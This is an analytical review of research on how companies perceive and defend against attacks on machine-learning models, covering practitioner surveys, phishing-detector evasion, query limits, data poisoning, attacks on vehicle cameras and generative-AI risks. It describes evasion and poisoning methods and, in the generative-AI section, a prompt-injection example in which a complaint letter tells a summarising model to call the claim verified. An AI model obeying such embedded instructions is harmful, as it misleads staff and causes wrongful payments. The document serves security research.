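An experiment could better show why companies do not deploy defences. Researchers could teach the engineers at some randomly chosen companies about the attacks, help them test their own models, and return a year later. If ignorance was the obstacle, these companies should have added more defences than the others, mainly where outsiders can reach the model. If nothing changed, the companies might have already judged the risk correctly, or the engineers might have lacked the authority to act. To distinguish between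 these two explanations, the researchers would need another group of companies that also gave somebody the responsibility and a budget. Mink and colleagues' interviews were a small step in this direction. Several participants wanted to learn more after hearing about the attacks, but the paper reports no follow-up on whether any of them did.

Companies could also measure how often attacks occur. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to put an upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If a company checks 1,650 randomly chosen inputs and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 550, the break-even point in the example with costly attacks. This works only if the checkers can recognise an attack, and it gives little information about future attackers. But if undefended companies with widely accessible models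 kept finding almost no attacks, that would support the view that they had judged the risk correctly. If they found frequent, expensive attacks that nobody had noticed, that would support Mink and colleagues' explanation.

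## 2023–2024: Whether the attacks researchers study fit the systems companies run

Raff and colleagues advised companies to look for attacks by checking a random sample of inputs by hand. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues had already tried something similar with a commercial phishing detector. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), they report many attempts to fool the detector, but no clear sign of the methods common in research papers. They argue that researchers and practitioners have different priorities, and that researchers should study more realistic attackers.

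The paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar that opened with Grosse's talk on her survey of practitioners. Some attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess", according to the slides for Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues' conference talk (2023). Anderson had made a similar complaint while at Microsoft. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) contrasted more than 2,300 papers in six years with a survey, presumably Microsoft's 28 interviews, in which almost 90% of organisations were not equipped to protect their models.

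The gradient in the title is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, that gives how fast the model's error rises when that part changes slightly. With $\ell$ again as the error, it is

$$\nabla_X\,\ell\big(f(X,\omega),Y\big).$$

An attacker who has the parameters $\omega$ can compute the gradient and nudge every pixel in the more damaging direction. Without the parameters, she can still estimate the gradient by changing one part of the input at a time and measuring how the model's score changes, which takes about one query per part.

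### What 88 papers assumed

Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

| What the papers did | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|
| Focused on attacks rather than defences | 72% |
| Considered evasion | 52% |
| Used only neural networks | 89% |
| Experimented on images | 63% |
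| Experimented on malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experimented on real machine learning systems | 20% |
| Never mentioned costs | 27% |

Many companies keep their data in tables and use simpler models than neural networks, so the third row shows a large gap. The fifth row is more surprising because these were security conferences, and security products face attackers every day. The count leaves out machine learning conferences, which publish many papers on attacks, so the proportions for the whole field could differ.

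Only three papers gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. Attack papers usually counted queries rather than money. Most defence papers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model, but attack papers already commonly limited what the attacker knows or can do.

These assumptions are hard to count precisely because researchers use the same words for different attackers. A white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper calls almost the same attacker "gray-box". A single sentence describes one black-box attacker as having no access to the target model but also having "API access to the target model". Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these terms and stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system.

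### Facebook's filters, phishing pages and a contest

Apruzzese and colleagues wrote the paper with people from industry, who supplied three case studies. The first describes how Facebook stops spam. Someone who posts a pornographic image with a link has to get past four layers of defence. The first layer detects scripts and bots, the second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting too quickly. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of image classifier that researchers typically attack. The first layer would probably catch an attacker who queried that classifier thousands of times in a short period. Blocked spammers also don't find out which layer caught them. The case study supports the view of Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees that a model is one step among many, but it gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops.

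For the second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Among more than 1,600 reports, they found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They quote a 2020 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. They present the forecast as a warning that practitioners ignored, although their own search does not support it.

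They then turned to a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages, most of which imitated well-known websites, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages before they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers' tricks were simple. They had changed the style of the imitated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped the logo or other elements on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods against text recognition for decades.

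This is good evidence that real attackers try to evade models and that simple tricks can work, but much weaker evidence that none of them computes gradients. The researchers examined only pages that left the detector unsure, so they would have missed any attack that made it confident that a phishing page was harmless. They also inspected screenshots by eye and could easily have overlooked changes too small to see. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that only the attacker could say for certain how she made a page. Their paper's ending is far more cautious than its title: "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!"

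The third case study is a contest held in 2021. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would pass them. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The person who came third used 608 queries and had finished by day 12. Judged by queries, the winning attack looks the easiest, although it may have taken the most work. Apruzzese and colleagues put the difference in time at a factor of eight. Two people for 42 days against one person for 12 is a factor of seven, and even that doesn't measure work, because the winners deliberately waited to see how the others did.

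Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to include the attacker's and defender's costs in their threat models. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, had raised the issue of cost in an online discussion in 2022. He said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Apruzzese and colleagues also ask companies to publish outlines of their systems and pay outsiders who find weaknesses. They ask researchers to release their code, which was available for only about half of the 88 papers.

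### Asking companies who can reach their models

Facebook and a phishing detector are unusual because opponents test them every day. In the survey of 139 practitioners, many respondents had dismissed attacks because outsiders couldn't reach their data or models, but nobody had measured how often that was true. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked about this directly in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024.

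The questionnaire was anonymous and ran from 21 April to 6 July 2023. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn and Slack groups, and excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question. About 77% of their companies had headquarters in North America or Europe, and just over half of the participants had models in production. Participants with several projects answered for one.

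Of the 271 participants, 32.8% reported that outsiders could query the model and see its outputs, 7.4% that outsiders could submit inputs without seeing the results, and 25.1% that outsiders had no access. Another 25.1% skipped at least one of the four questions about access. Among those who answered all four, about 44% reported that outsiders could query the model and see its outputs, and about 34% reported no access.

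Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with what each attack requires. They included five of the attacks covered so far and added property inference, which uses the model's parameters to work out a general characteristic of the training data, such as the proportion of women among a hospital's patients.

| Attack | What an outsider has to reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Inputs and parameters | 4.1% |
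| Black-box evasion | Inputs, but not parameters | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Queries and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Property inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

Even the rarest combination, at 4.1%, covers about eleven companies, so for every attack there are some companies where outsiders can reach what they need to carry it out. Grosse and colleagues sometimes call these companies' models vulnerable, but they didn't attack any of the models. A model that anyone can query may still withstand an attack or be of no interest to attackers.

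Training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and public in 6.6%. This is broadly consistent with the view of some practitioners in the earlier survey that poisoners couldn't reach their data. That reasoning applies less well to evasion, because a large minority of companies accepted inputs from outsiders. The exact share is unclear, because Grosse and colleagues give 39.5% in the text, but their table of queries adds up to 44.4% and their table of access patterns to at least 46.4%.

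### An attack that needs 500 queries

A model that accepts queries may still allow too few for an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked how many queries an outsider could make during the whole time the model was available, and compared the answers with two published reviews of attacks.

| Queries allowed or needed | Participants allowing this many | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
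|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – | – |

The attacks in eight of the eleven evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a query limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues say that access in practice is nearly all or nothing, and that research concentrates on the amounts in between.

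Comparing the columns row by row exaggerates the mismatch, though, because an attack that needs 500 queries can also be run on a model that allows a million. It can be run on every model that allows at least 1,000 queries, which is 24.1% of the sample (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6), and possibly on some or all of the 4.8% that allow between 100 and 1,000. The total is therefore between 24.1% and 28.9%, or between 30% and 36% if people who didn't reply are excluded.

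| Queries the attack needs | Smallest share of models it fits | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.9% | 44.4% |
| 500 | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| 50,000 | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 15.6% | 16.7% |

Most of the models that allow a 500-query attack have no query limit, so they also allow one that needs a million queries. Reducing the number of queries needed from a million to 500 makes between 7 and 13 percentage points more of the sample reachable. Reducing it further, to 50, could add up to 20 points. This supports Grosse and colleagues' recommendation that researchers aim for fewer than 100 queries.

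The query counts are not quite comparable either. Researchers usually count the queries needed to alter one input, whereas the survey asked about the total over the model's lifetime. An attacker who is limited to 1,000 queries and needs 500 per input can alter only two inputs. She can do better by using all her queries to train a substitute model and developing her attacks on that.

However, attacks on company models may need fewer queries than attacks on the images in research papers. About 27% of participants had models with 10 to 100 features (separate pieces of information about each case). If a model has 50 features and returns a score, an attacker can estimate its gradient with about 50 queries, compared with 10,000 for a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels. The attacker would have to know the features and be able to change them separately, which is often impossible. Skilled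 attackers can also manage with fewer queries. The winners of the phishing contest used an average of 32 per page, although the detectors returned exact scores, which made the task easier.

As printed, the questionnaire's lowest answer to the question about queries is "<10", with no option for zero. Grosse and colleagues seem to have counted these answers as "none", the largest group in the table. Some of that 36.5% may therefore allow a few queries, which matters if an attacker has prepared an input on a substitute model and needs only one attempt.

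### How much of the data can a poisoner change?

Grosse and colleagues made a similar comparison for poisoning. In a published review of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks in 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 described attacks that altered between 10% and 30%, and the other 12 described attacks that altered less.

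Few companies give outsiders access to their training data, so Grosse and colleagues used the share that came from public sources, such as the internet, as a rough measure of how much a poisoner could change. Of the participants, 30.3% used no public data, and another 20.4% got less than 10% of their data from public sources. They estimate that at most 10.7% of participants got between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, and conclude that this range, the one most studied, was the rarest in practice.

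That conclusion is shaky because the answer options skipped from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%". No option matched a participant who took 20% of the data from public sources, and 20% is in the middle of the supposedly rare range.

A better reason to think researchers have been too generous to attackers is that the public share of the data is only an upper limit on what one attacker can change. Public data comes from many places, and one attacker controls few of them. At the fraud-scoring bank, anyone with an account can contribute to the training data. But if the bank trains on a million payments a month, a gang would have to add about 110,000 payments to make up 10% of the data. A backdoor that works with 0.1% would need about 1,000. Grosse and colleagues do mention papers that alter less than 3% of the data, and they ask for more such work.

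### Routes the survey did not count

Training data can contain material written by outsiders even if they can't access the dataset. Among participants who said outsiders couldn't access their training data, at least 42% took 1% or more of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. Someone could alter this data without access to the company's files by editing a web page before the company copies it. Companies may filter such material, but the survey didn't ask about quality checks.

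Reused models give attackers another route. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, continuing to train someone else's finished model on their own data, and only about a quarter said they used no third-party models. A backdoor in the original model may survive fine-tuning. The attacker then needs access to the supplier instead of the company, so the 4.7% in the table above doesn't include this kind of backdoor.

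The survey also left out insiders, such as the data labellers whose sabotage came up in the earlier survey. When Grosse and colleagues define levels of access, they count clients as part of the company and use "third party" for anyone else. By that definition, the merchants who receive the bank's fraud scores are not third parties, although they are the people best placed to steal the model. The questionnaire didn't define "third party", so participants may have understood it differently. If they followed the researchers' definition, the 35.3% for model stealing is probably too low.

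The answers could also make access look more restricted than it will be later, because nearly half of the participants did not report a model in production, and an unfinished model has no outside users. Some participants may also be mistaken about their own systems, like the engineer with the public API whom Mink and colleagues interviewed.

Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between knowledge of AI security and more restricted access. Access may depend more on what a company sells than on what its engineers think about attacks. But the researchers used a strict significance threshold because they were running 56 tests. In a sample of this size, a correlation weaker than about 0.23 would not have passed it, so security knowledge may still have a modest effect.

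These gaps mostly make the attack surface look smaller than it is, which strengthens the finding that the attacks have real targets. They also weaken the claim that researchers assume attackers have too much access, but less so for some attacks, because outsiders still rarely have a company's model parameters or the ability to rewrite a fifth of its training data. The EU's AI Act requires companies to address attacks including poisoning and evasion "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider those two words crucial because not every attack is possible on every system.

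### The case for studying the worst case

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on defences against evasion, gives the best-known reason to keep testing defences against attackers who have a model's parameters, even if real attackers rarely do. Some defences had only made the gradient hard to use, so standard attacks failed and the models seemed robust. The paper describes attacks that work around this obstacle, and they defeated seven of the nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. All seven would have passed a test against the attackers of the day. Defences also have to withstand future attacks, and a company that installs a defence usually can't predict who will attack it.

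Another argument is that the details of a model can become known. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Parameters can leak, some companies publish them, and a manager can quickly open an internal model to customers. Knowing the model may also help an attacker less than one would expect. Apruzzese and colleagues cite Song and Mittal, who found a much smaller gap between white-box and black-box membership inference attacks than earlier estimates had suggested.

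Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the individual papers they reviewed are correct, and that it is appropriate for researchers to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge. But they object to the balance of research across the field, and to treating an attack's success in the laboratory as evidence that companies should pay to prevent it. They also want more research on defences against attackers with limited knowledge, although some researchers reject such defences as relying on secrecy.

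The disagreement is partly about two uses of the same experiment. Giving the attacker every advantage is a sensible way to test whether a defence works. But a company deciding whether the defence is worth its cost also needs to know how likely an attack is, which the experiment doesn't measure.

The worst case that researchers usually assume gives attackers too much freedom in some ways, but it also rules out methods that real attackers use. A defence against the strongest attacker should stop weaker ones only if they follow the same rules. Image researchers typically let the attacker change every pixel by a small amount. The phishers removed logos, which this rule does not allow, so a model could pass the laboratory test and still fail against them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already called it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems,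 and noted that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

Later papers have mostly argued about the gap without measuring it again. Two concern network intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of an attack in a network's traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) faults earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models keep changing, which could make an attack outdated. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that these systems are not built for outsiders to query and that attackers don't have their gradients. It also cites Apruzzese and colleagues to argue that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade these systems. But their two studies of real attackers covered spam and phishing, so they had little opportunity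 to find such evidence.

An attacker who doesn't compute gradients could make random changes to a file, keep the ones that work best and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats this as much the same as a gradient attack, but with a less efficient search. If so, gradient attacks are a reasonable guide to what a patient attacker could achieve by trial and error. However, the similarity is an assumption, and a less efficient search takes more attempts, which many companies in the access survey didn't allow.

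### Thirty-two incidents

Records of real attacks could settle some of these arguments. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected cases in a database of 32 AI security incidents. The researchers built it because published reports usually omit details about the company and its system, which makes it hard to work out what the attacker wanted or how the company could have prevented the attack.

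Many of the incidents happened because organisations hadn't followed established practice for ordinary security or for privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what data reveals about people. For direct attacks on AI, Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control may help somewhat, but they found little research on what good practice would be. The pattern of incidents fits the survey of 139 practitioners, where ordinary attacks also seemed to outnumber attacks on machine learning.

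A collection like this can show how incidents happen, but not how often. It contains only the 32 cases that somebody noticed and was willing to report, and ordinary break-ins may be easier to notice than well-made adversarial examples. Companies also have little incentive to report. In a note on its history, the AI Incident Database describes corporations as among the parties best placed to catalogue incidents. The project had hoped that they and governments would share what they knew, but after eight years this had not happened as intended.

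Some of the same researchers have since worked on how to report incidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) discusses reporting for AI agents that an attacker has compromised.

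## 2020–2026: What makers of vehicles and camera systems say about physical attacks

The survey of 271 practitioners measured access by asking who could reach a company's data and query its model. A car's camera photographs whatever is beside the road, so someone who alters a road sign can mislead the model without contacting the company. Outsiders can mislead drones, surveillance cameras and face recognition in the same way. Physical attacks matter most to the people who build these systems, but those people provided very little of the survey evidence.

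### About 25 people from the car industry

Of the 271 participants, 9.2%, or about 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Grosse and colleagues identified them with a separate question but published no results for them alone. Such results would have been imprecise, because even if the 25 had been a random sample, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

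None of the survey's 43 questions mentioned physical attacks. The closest ones asked whether third parties could access the data that a finished model receives, or its outputs. An engineer whose model reads speed limit signs could truthfully answer "not accessible at all" to both, because the images stay inside the car and no outsider sees the outputs. The survey would then count the model as closed to outsiders, even though they could tamper with the signs. Its figures for evasion therefore probably leave out many systems that are open to physical attacks.

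The earlier studies contain little about physical attacks. Such attacks received no votes in Microsoft's 2020 interviews, apparently because the interviewees made no cars or drones. In the survey of 139 practitioners, the two people who reported dangerous recognition errors in autonomous vehicles doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The video surveillance worker whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described how the company kept intruders off its network, which doesn't prevent attacks that use something a person wears or holds up in front of the camera. None of these studies gives separate results for makers of drones, surveillance cameras or face recognition.

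*Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) lists a study that sorted experts' views on the cybersecurity and privacy of connected and autonomous vehicles into themes. That subject is much wider than physical attacks, and an expert who worries about stolen location data or a remote break-in may have no opinion about altered signs.

### How researchers and officials rate the risk

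Several published ratings of physical attacks on vehicles come from researchers and officials, though readers could easily mistake them for the industry's view. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues (2021) wrote *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They reviewed published research, made up five attack scenarios and rated each one. Eight people, including one from the car parts supplier Continental, reviewed the report but did not give their own ratings.

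Four of the scenarios compare as follows. "Cascade effect" means how far the damage could spread.

| Scenario | Impact | Cascade effect | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs or lane markings | Medium to high | Low | Easy to hard |
| Poisoned training data for stop signs | High | Medium | Easy to difficult |
| An intruder in the car's network changes what the planning model receives | High | High | Difficult |
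| A false software update from the maker's servers | High to crucial | High | Medium |

Altered signs have the lowest ratings in the table for impact and cascade effect. A changed sign affects only the cars that pass it, and road workers can restore it within hours of someone noticing, while a false update could reach every car of the same model. Dede and colleagues still expect that an altered sign could kill drivers, passengers or pedestrians.

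They also call attacks on models an "immediate threat" to autonomous vehicles, but describe the known cases as theoretical analysis and controlled experiments. These statements can both be true if "immediate" means that an attacker could do this today. But a carmaker deciding what to fix first also needs to know how likely an attack is.

Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers for *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*. They introduced measures of how exposed a vehicle is to each attack and how severe the result would be, and based their ratings on their reading of the literature, not on answers from manufacturers. They concluded that the field needs more realistic security evaluations and a better balance between the sensors and attacks that researchers study.

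Physical attacks fall under one of the 14 top risks in the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The group consists of representatives of EU member states, the European Commission and ENISA. The top risks were drawn from 107 that national experts identified and rated for impact and likelihood. In the relevant one, an attacker uses "adversarial techniques" to change how an automated driving system works. This risk is broader than physical attacks, but the research cited in support of it includes altered signs, projected images and false signals to laser sensors.

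The list includes only risks rated at least "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood. No risk received a higher combination, so all 14 are tied and appear in no particular order. The experts generally gave lower scores to risks involving sensors, which may seem to contradict their high rating for adversarial techniques, but the assessment classifies an attack by where the error occurs. When a camera is pointed at a misleading sign, it takes an accurate picture and the model misinterprets it, so the scores in the chapter on sensors don't cover this kind of attack.

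The experts considered an attack directly on a vehicle's onboard AI plausible and the possible harm severe, but they did not base this rating on past attacks. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, nobody had recorded such an attack by January 2026, though one would be hard to prove. The experts may also have had unusually capable attackers in mind. The Commission published the assessment alongside its *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), and several of the top risks involve a hostile government putting pressure on a manufacturer or supplier. An engineer thinking about vandals could reasonably rate the likelihood lower.

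The two EU documents don't show that concern rose between 2021 and 2026, because their ratings came from different people using different scales and lists of risks.

### What Tesla and Mobileye replied

Manufacturers have commented more directly when researchers demonstrated attacks on their products. Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported in 2019 that stickers on the road could make a Tesla detect a lane that wasn't there. Dede and colleagues point out that the lab had not shown this in real driving conditions. Tesla replied, in a statement the lab published with its findings, that altered lane markings were not a real-world concern because a driver can override the system at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be prepared to do so.

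In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that some older Teslas had read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph and begun to accelerate. The cars used a camera system from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to many carmakers. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could have fooled a human too. It added that autonomous vehicles would supplement cameras with other information, such as maps built from data that many cars collect.

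These are public statements by companies whose products had just failed a demonstration, so they are weak evidence of what the engineers thought. An engineer may have agreed with the statement and still worked on a fix. Each company was also responding to a particular demonstration, not to a general question about how much physical attacks worried it. Two replies can't represent an industry, especially since companies that say nothing may be more or less worried.

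Tesla's reply also depends on having a driver in the car who remains responsible for driving, so it applies to driver assistance but not to driverless vehicles.

### How to test the companies' argument

Together, the replies amount to an argument that fooling a model is not enough to cause an accident, because a driver, a map or another sensor will correct the mistake. The argument is plausible, and most of it can be tested.

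Mobileye's claim about human drivers would be the easiest to check. Researchers could show people a film of the altered sign as it appears from a moving car and ask them for the speed limit. If nearly everyone answered 35, the claim would be wrong for that sign. If many answered 85, the sign would be a hazard for people too, although a driver who misread it might still realise that 85 mph makes no sense on a city street. Dede and colleagues similarly think a human driver would probably have noticed the stickers in the Tesla demonstration and handled them with common sense.

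Tesla's argument depends on the driver noticing the problem in time. At 60 km/h a car travels about 17 metres a second, so a driver who takes two seconds to notice and react has gone 33 metres. A fair test would use ordinary drivers in a simulator or on a closed track, without telling them about the altered markings. Researchers would count how many corrected the car before it left its lane. Professional test drivers who expected a trick would make the system look safer than it is.

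More automation weakens the argument. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and let the driver stop steering until alerted to take over. A fooled model may be confident in its wrong answer and so fail to trigger that alert.

Dede and colleagues recommend maps and additional sensors, which could protect a driverless car but may also disagree. For example, the map might give a limit of 100 km/h while the camera reads 50. If there are roadworks, the camera is probably right, and a car that always trusted the map would drive past the workers at twice the limit. But if someone has altered the sign, the map is right. The manufacturer has to choose a rule for such conflicts, and altered signs remain a problem wherever that rule favours the camera.

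Additional sensors can have weaknesses too. The NIS Cooperation Group cites researchers who showed in 2025 that an attacker 110 metres away could deceive the laser sensor of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. Fooling a camera and a laser sensor at the same moment is harder than fooling one of them, but how much harder depends on how the car combines their readings.

Researchers would therefore need to test complete vehicles, with their maps and all their sensors running, and report what the vehicle did as well as what the model detected. In one such test from 2020, which the NIS Cooperation Group also cites, a false road sign in a digital billboard advertisement made a car on autopilot stop in the middle of the road. Grosse and Alahi still list studies of whole systems among the areas that need more research.

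An attack that works on a complete vehicle may still be rare. Chakraborty and Chen (2024) wrote *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* because an attack's success in experiments doesn't show how much danger it poses in daily life. They argue that high costs, visible equipment and difficult preparation can deter attackers. One attack would require about $10,000 worth of equipment, and passersby could see the attacker setting it up. That is a good reason to worry less about that attack, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a sticker, which costs almost nothing.

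Carmakers could measure how often people tamper with signs. According to Dede and colleagues, autonomous cars constantly send information back to the manufacturer, particularly when the model is very uncertain. A manufacturer could list places where its cars' camera readings repeatedly differ from the map, and send people to inspect a random sample. If they found no tampering at 1,000 places, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that tampering explained the mismatch at fewer than 0.3% of the listed places.

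An altered sign stays in place, so an inspector could visit it and tell a sticker from mud. Inspections would miss signs at places not on the map and projected images, which disappear when the projector is switched off. Even so, inspections would provide better evidence than a press statement or an expert's estimate.

### What vehicle rules make manufacturers assess

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling cyber risks from a vehicle's development until after its sale. In the EU, a manufacturer must show it has this system before it can get approval to sell a new type of vehicle. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the regulation's list of threats includes manipulating and spoofing sensor inputs. Manufacturers must show how they prevent, detect and monitor such attacks.

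ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes how to carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment. The manufacturer identifies what needs protection and how an attacker could cause damage. It then rates how bad the damage would be and how feasible the attack is, and decides whether to remove the resulting risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it.

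This method can cover physical attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites researchers who applied it to the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, with attacks on traffic signs as one scenario. The paper notes that Grosse and Alahi rated exposure and severity but did not complete the analysis.

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) warns that existing cybersecurity standards may not apply to AI components and proposes separate security audits for them. Before an audit, assessors would rate each threat on a four-level scale, from theoretical research to a weakness exploited in practice. If the NIS Cooperation Group is right that nobody has recorded an attack on a vehicle's onboard AI, such attacks have not reached the highest level.

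Other rules deal with AI that fails without an attacker. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, is mainly about wrong outputs and malfunctions. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for accuracy and robustness, as well as cybersecurity, that vehicle approval rules will have to take into account when AI serves as a safety component. Work on ordinary failures can also make attacks harder. A manufacturer that trains its model on dirty, faded and graffiti-covered signs may stop some crude alterations from fooling it, even if its engineers never considered attackers. But training on worn signs is a poor substitute for testing against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

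A manufacturer that is required to assess an attack may not consider it a priority. Suppose two carmakers analyse altered stop signs, and both conclude that the worst outcome would be a death. The first rates the attack as unlikely to succeed, notes that the driver can brake, and accepts the remaining risk. The second rates it as feasible, assigns five engineers to the problem, and tests its cars against altered signs every month. An approval authority might accept both approaches.

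The law requires an assessment from both companies, so having one doesn't distinguish them. Their ratings, test results and budgets would, but manufacturers rarely publish these. Researchers could ask for them in an anonymous survey. They would need to question perception engineers separately from the staff who prepare the approval documents, because those staff could truthfully report that the company had assessed physical attacks even if no engineer had ever tested for one.

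## 2023–2026: Surveys after companies adopted generative AI

Carmakers build or commission the models whose risks they have to assess. But since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many companies that have never trained a model have adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT from their 2023 survey. Newer surveys include them, so the kinds of people surveyed changed at about the same time as the meaning of "AI security".

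### What "AI security" now covers

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, which makes prompt injection possible. If the fraud-scoring bank also used a language model to summarise complaint letters, a fraudster could add a line to her letter instructing the model to describe the complaint as already verified. If the model followed that instruction, a clerk might refund money the bank never owed.

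Recent surveys group this attack with several problems that need no attacker. Some of these problems involve agents, which use credentials (passwords or access tokens) to act on a company's systems.

| Concern | At the bank | Who or what causes the harm | Closest older problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A letter contains an instruction that the model follows | An attacker | Evasion |
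| Data leak through a chatbot | A clerk pastes customers' records into a public chatbot | Usually a careless employee | Data protection |
| Unapproved tools, or "shadow AI" | An analyst uses a banned chatbot to summarise a confidential incident | An employee saving time | Unapproved software |
| Agent with company credentials | An agent that can issue refunds pays the wrong person | An attacker or a model error | Access control |

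Prompt injection is similar to evasion, since in both the attacker writes an input that makes the model give a wrong output. The other three have little to do with how a model learns. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies worried about evasion or poisoning in 2022. In 2026 the same 20 still do, and another 50 worry about staff pasting data into chatbots. A survey about "AI security" would show concern rising from 20% to 70%, although no additional company worried about evasion or poisoning.

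### What respondents worry about

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The share who named "advancement of adversarial capabilities" fell from 47% to 29%. "Adversarial" here refers to attackers' growing ability to use AI, for instance to deceive employees, and not to adversarial examples. Neither answer is about evasion or poisoning of a company's own model.

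The percentages suggest that respondents could name only one concern. If so, they may worry about attackers as much as before but worry about leaks even more.

The World Economic Forum also appears to have asked respondents whether each risk on a list had increased or decreased over the past year, so a respondent could have said that every risk had increased. It writes that 87% identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but 87% is probably the share who thought these vulnerabilities had increased, and no other risk had a higher share.

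According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included executives, public-sector security leaders, academics and members of civil society, so some presumably weren't responsible for protecting a company's models.

For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen people in Ireland and the UK for an hour each about trustworthy AI. Three people, all working in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, raised data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Three raised sensitive data leaking into a model. One participant was adding AI to a product that would hold data from competing clients, so a leak could reveal one client's figures to another. Four said that the volume of attacks had grown, and some of them thought AI had made hacking easier, which is a concern about attackers using AI rather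 than about attacks on machine learning.

Three participants found their existing security measures sufficient for at least part of their AI. Two had non-technical jobs and the third was a cybersecurity analyst. One of the three had also raised concerns about data leaks.

The three people who raised poisoning and adversarial attacks were 20% of the sample. In the survey of 139 practitioners, at most 15% brought up attacks on machine learning before the researchers named any. These figures are too imprecise to show a change. McCormack and colleagues also recruited through their own professional networks and interviewed no machine learning engineers. Their interviewees were more likely to buy, manage or secure AI than to build it, as are many companies that now use it.

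### Attacks that people say they have met

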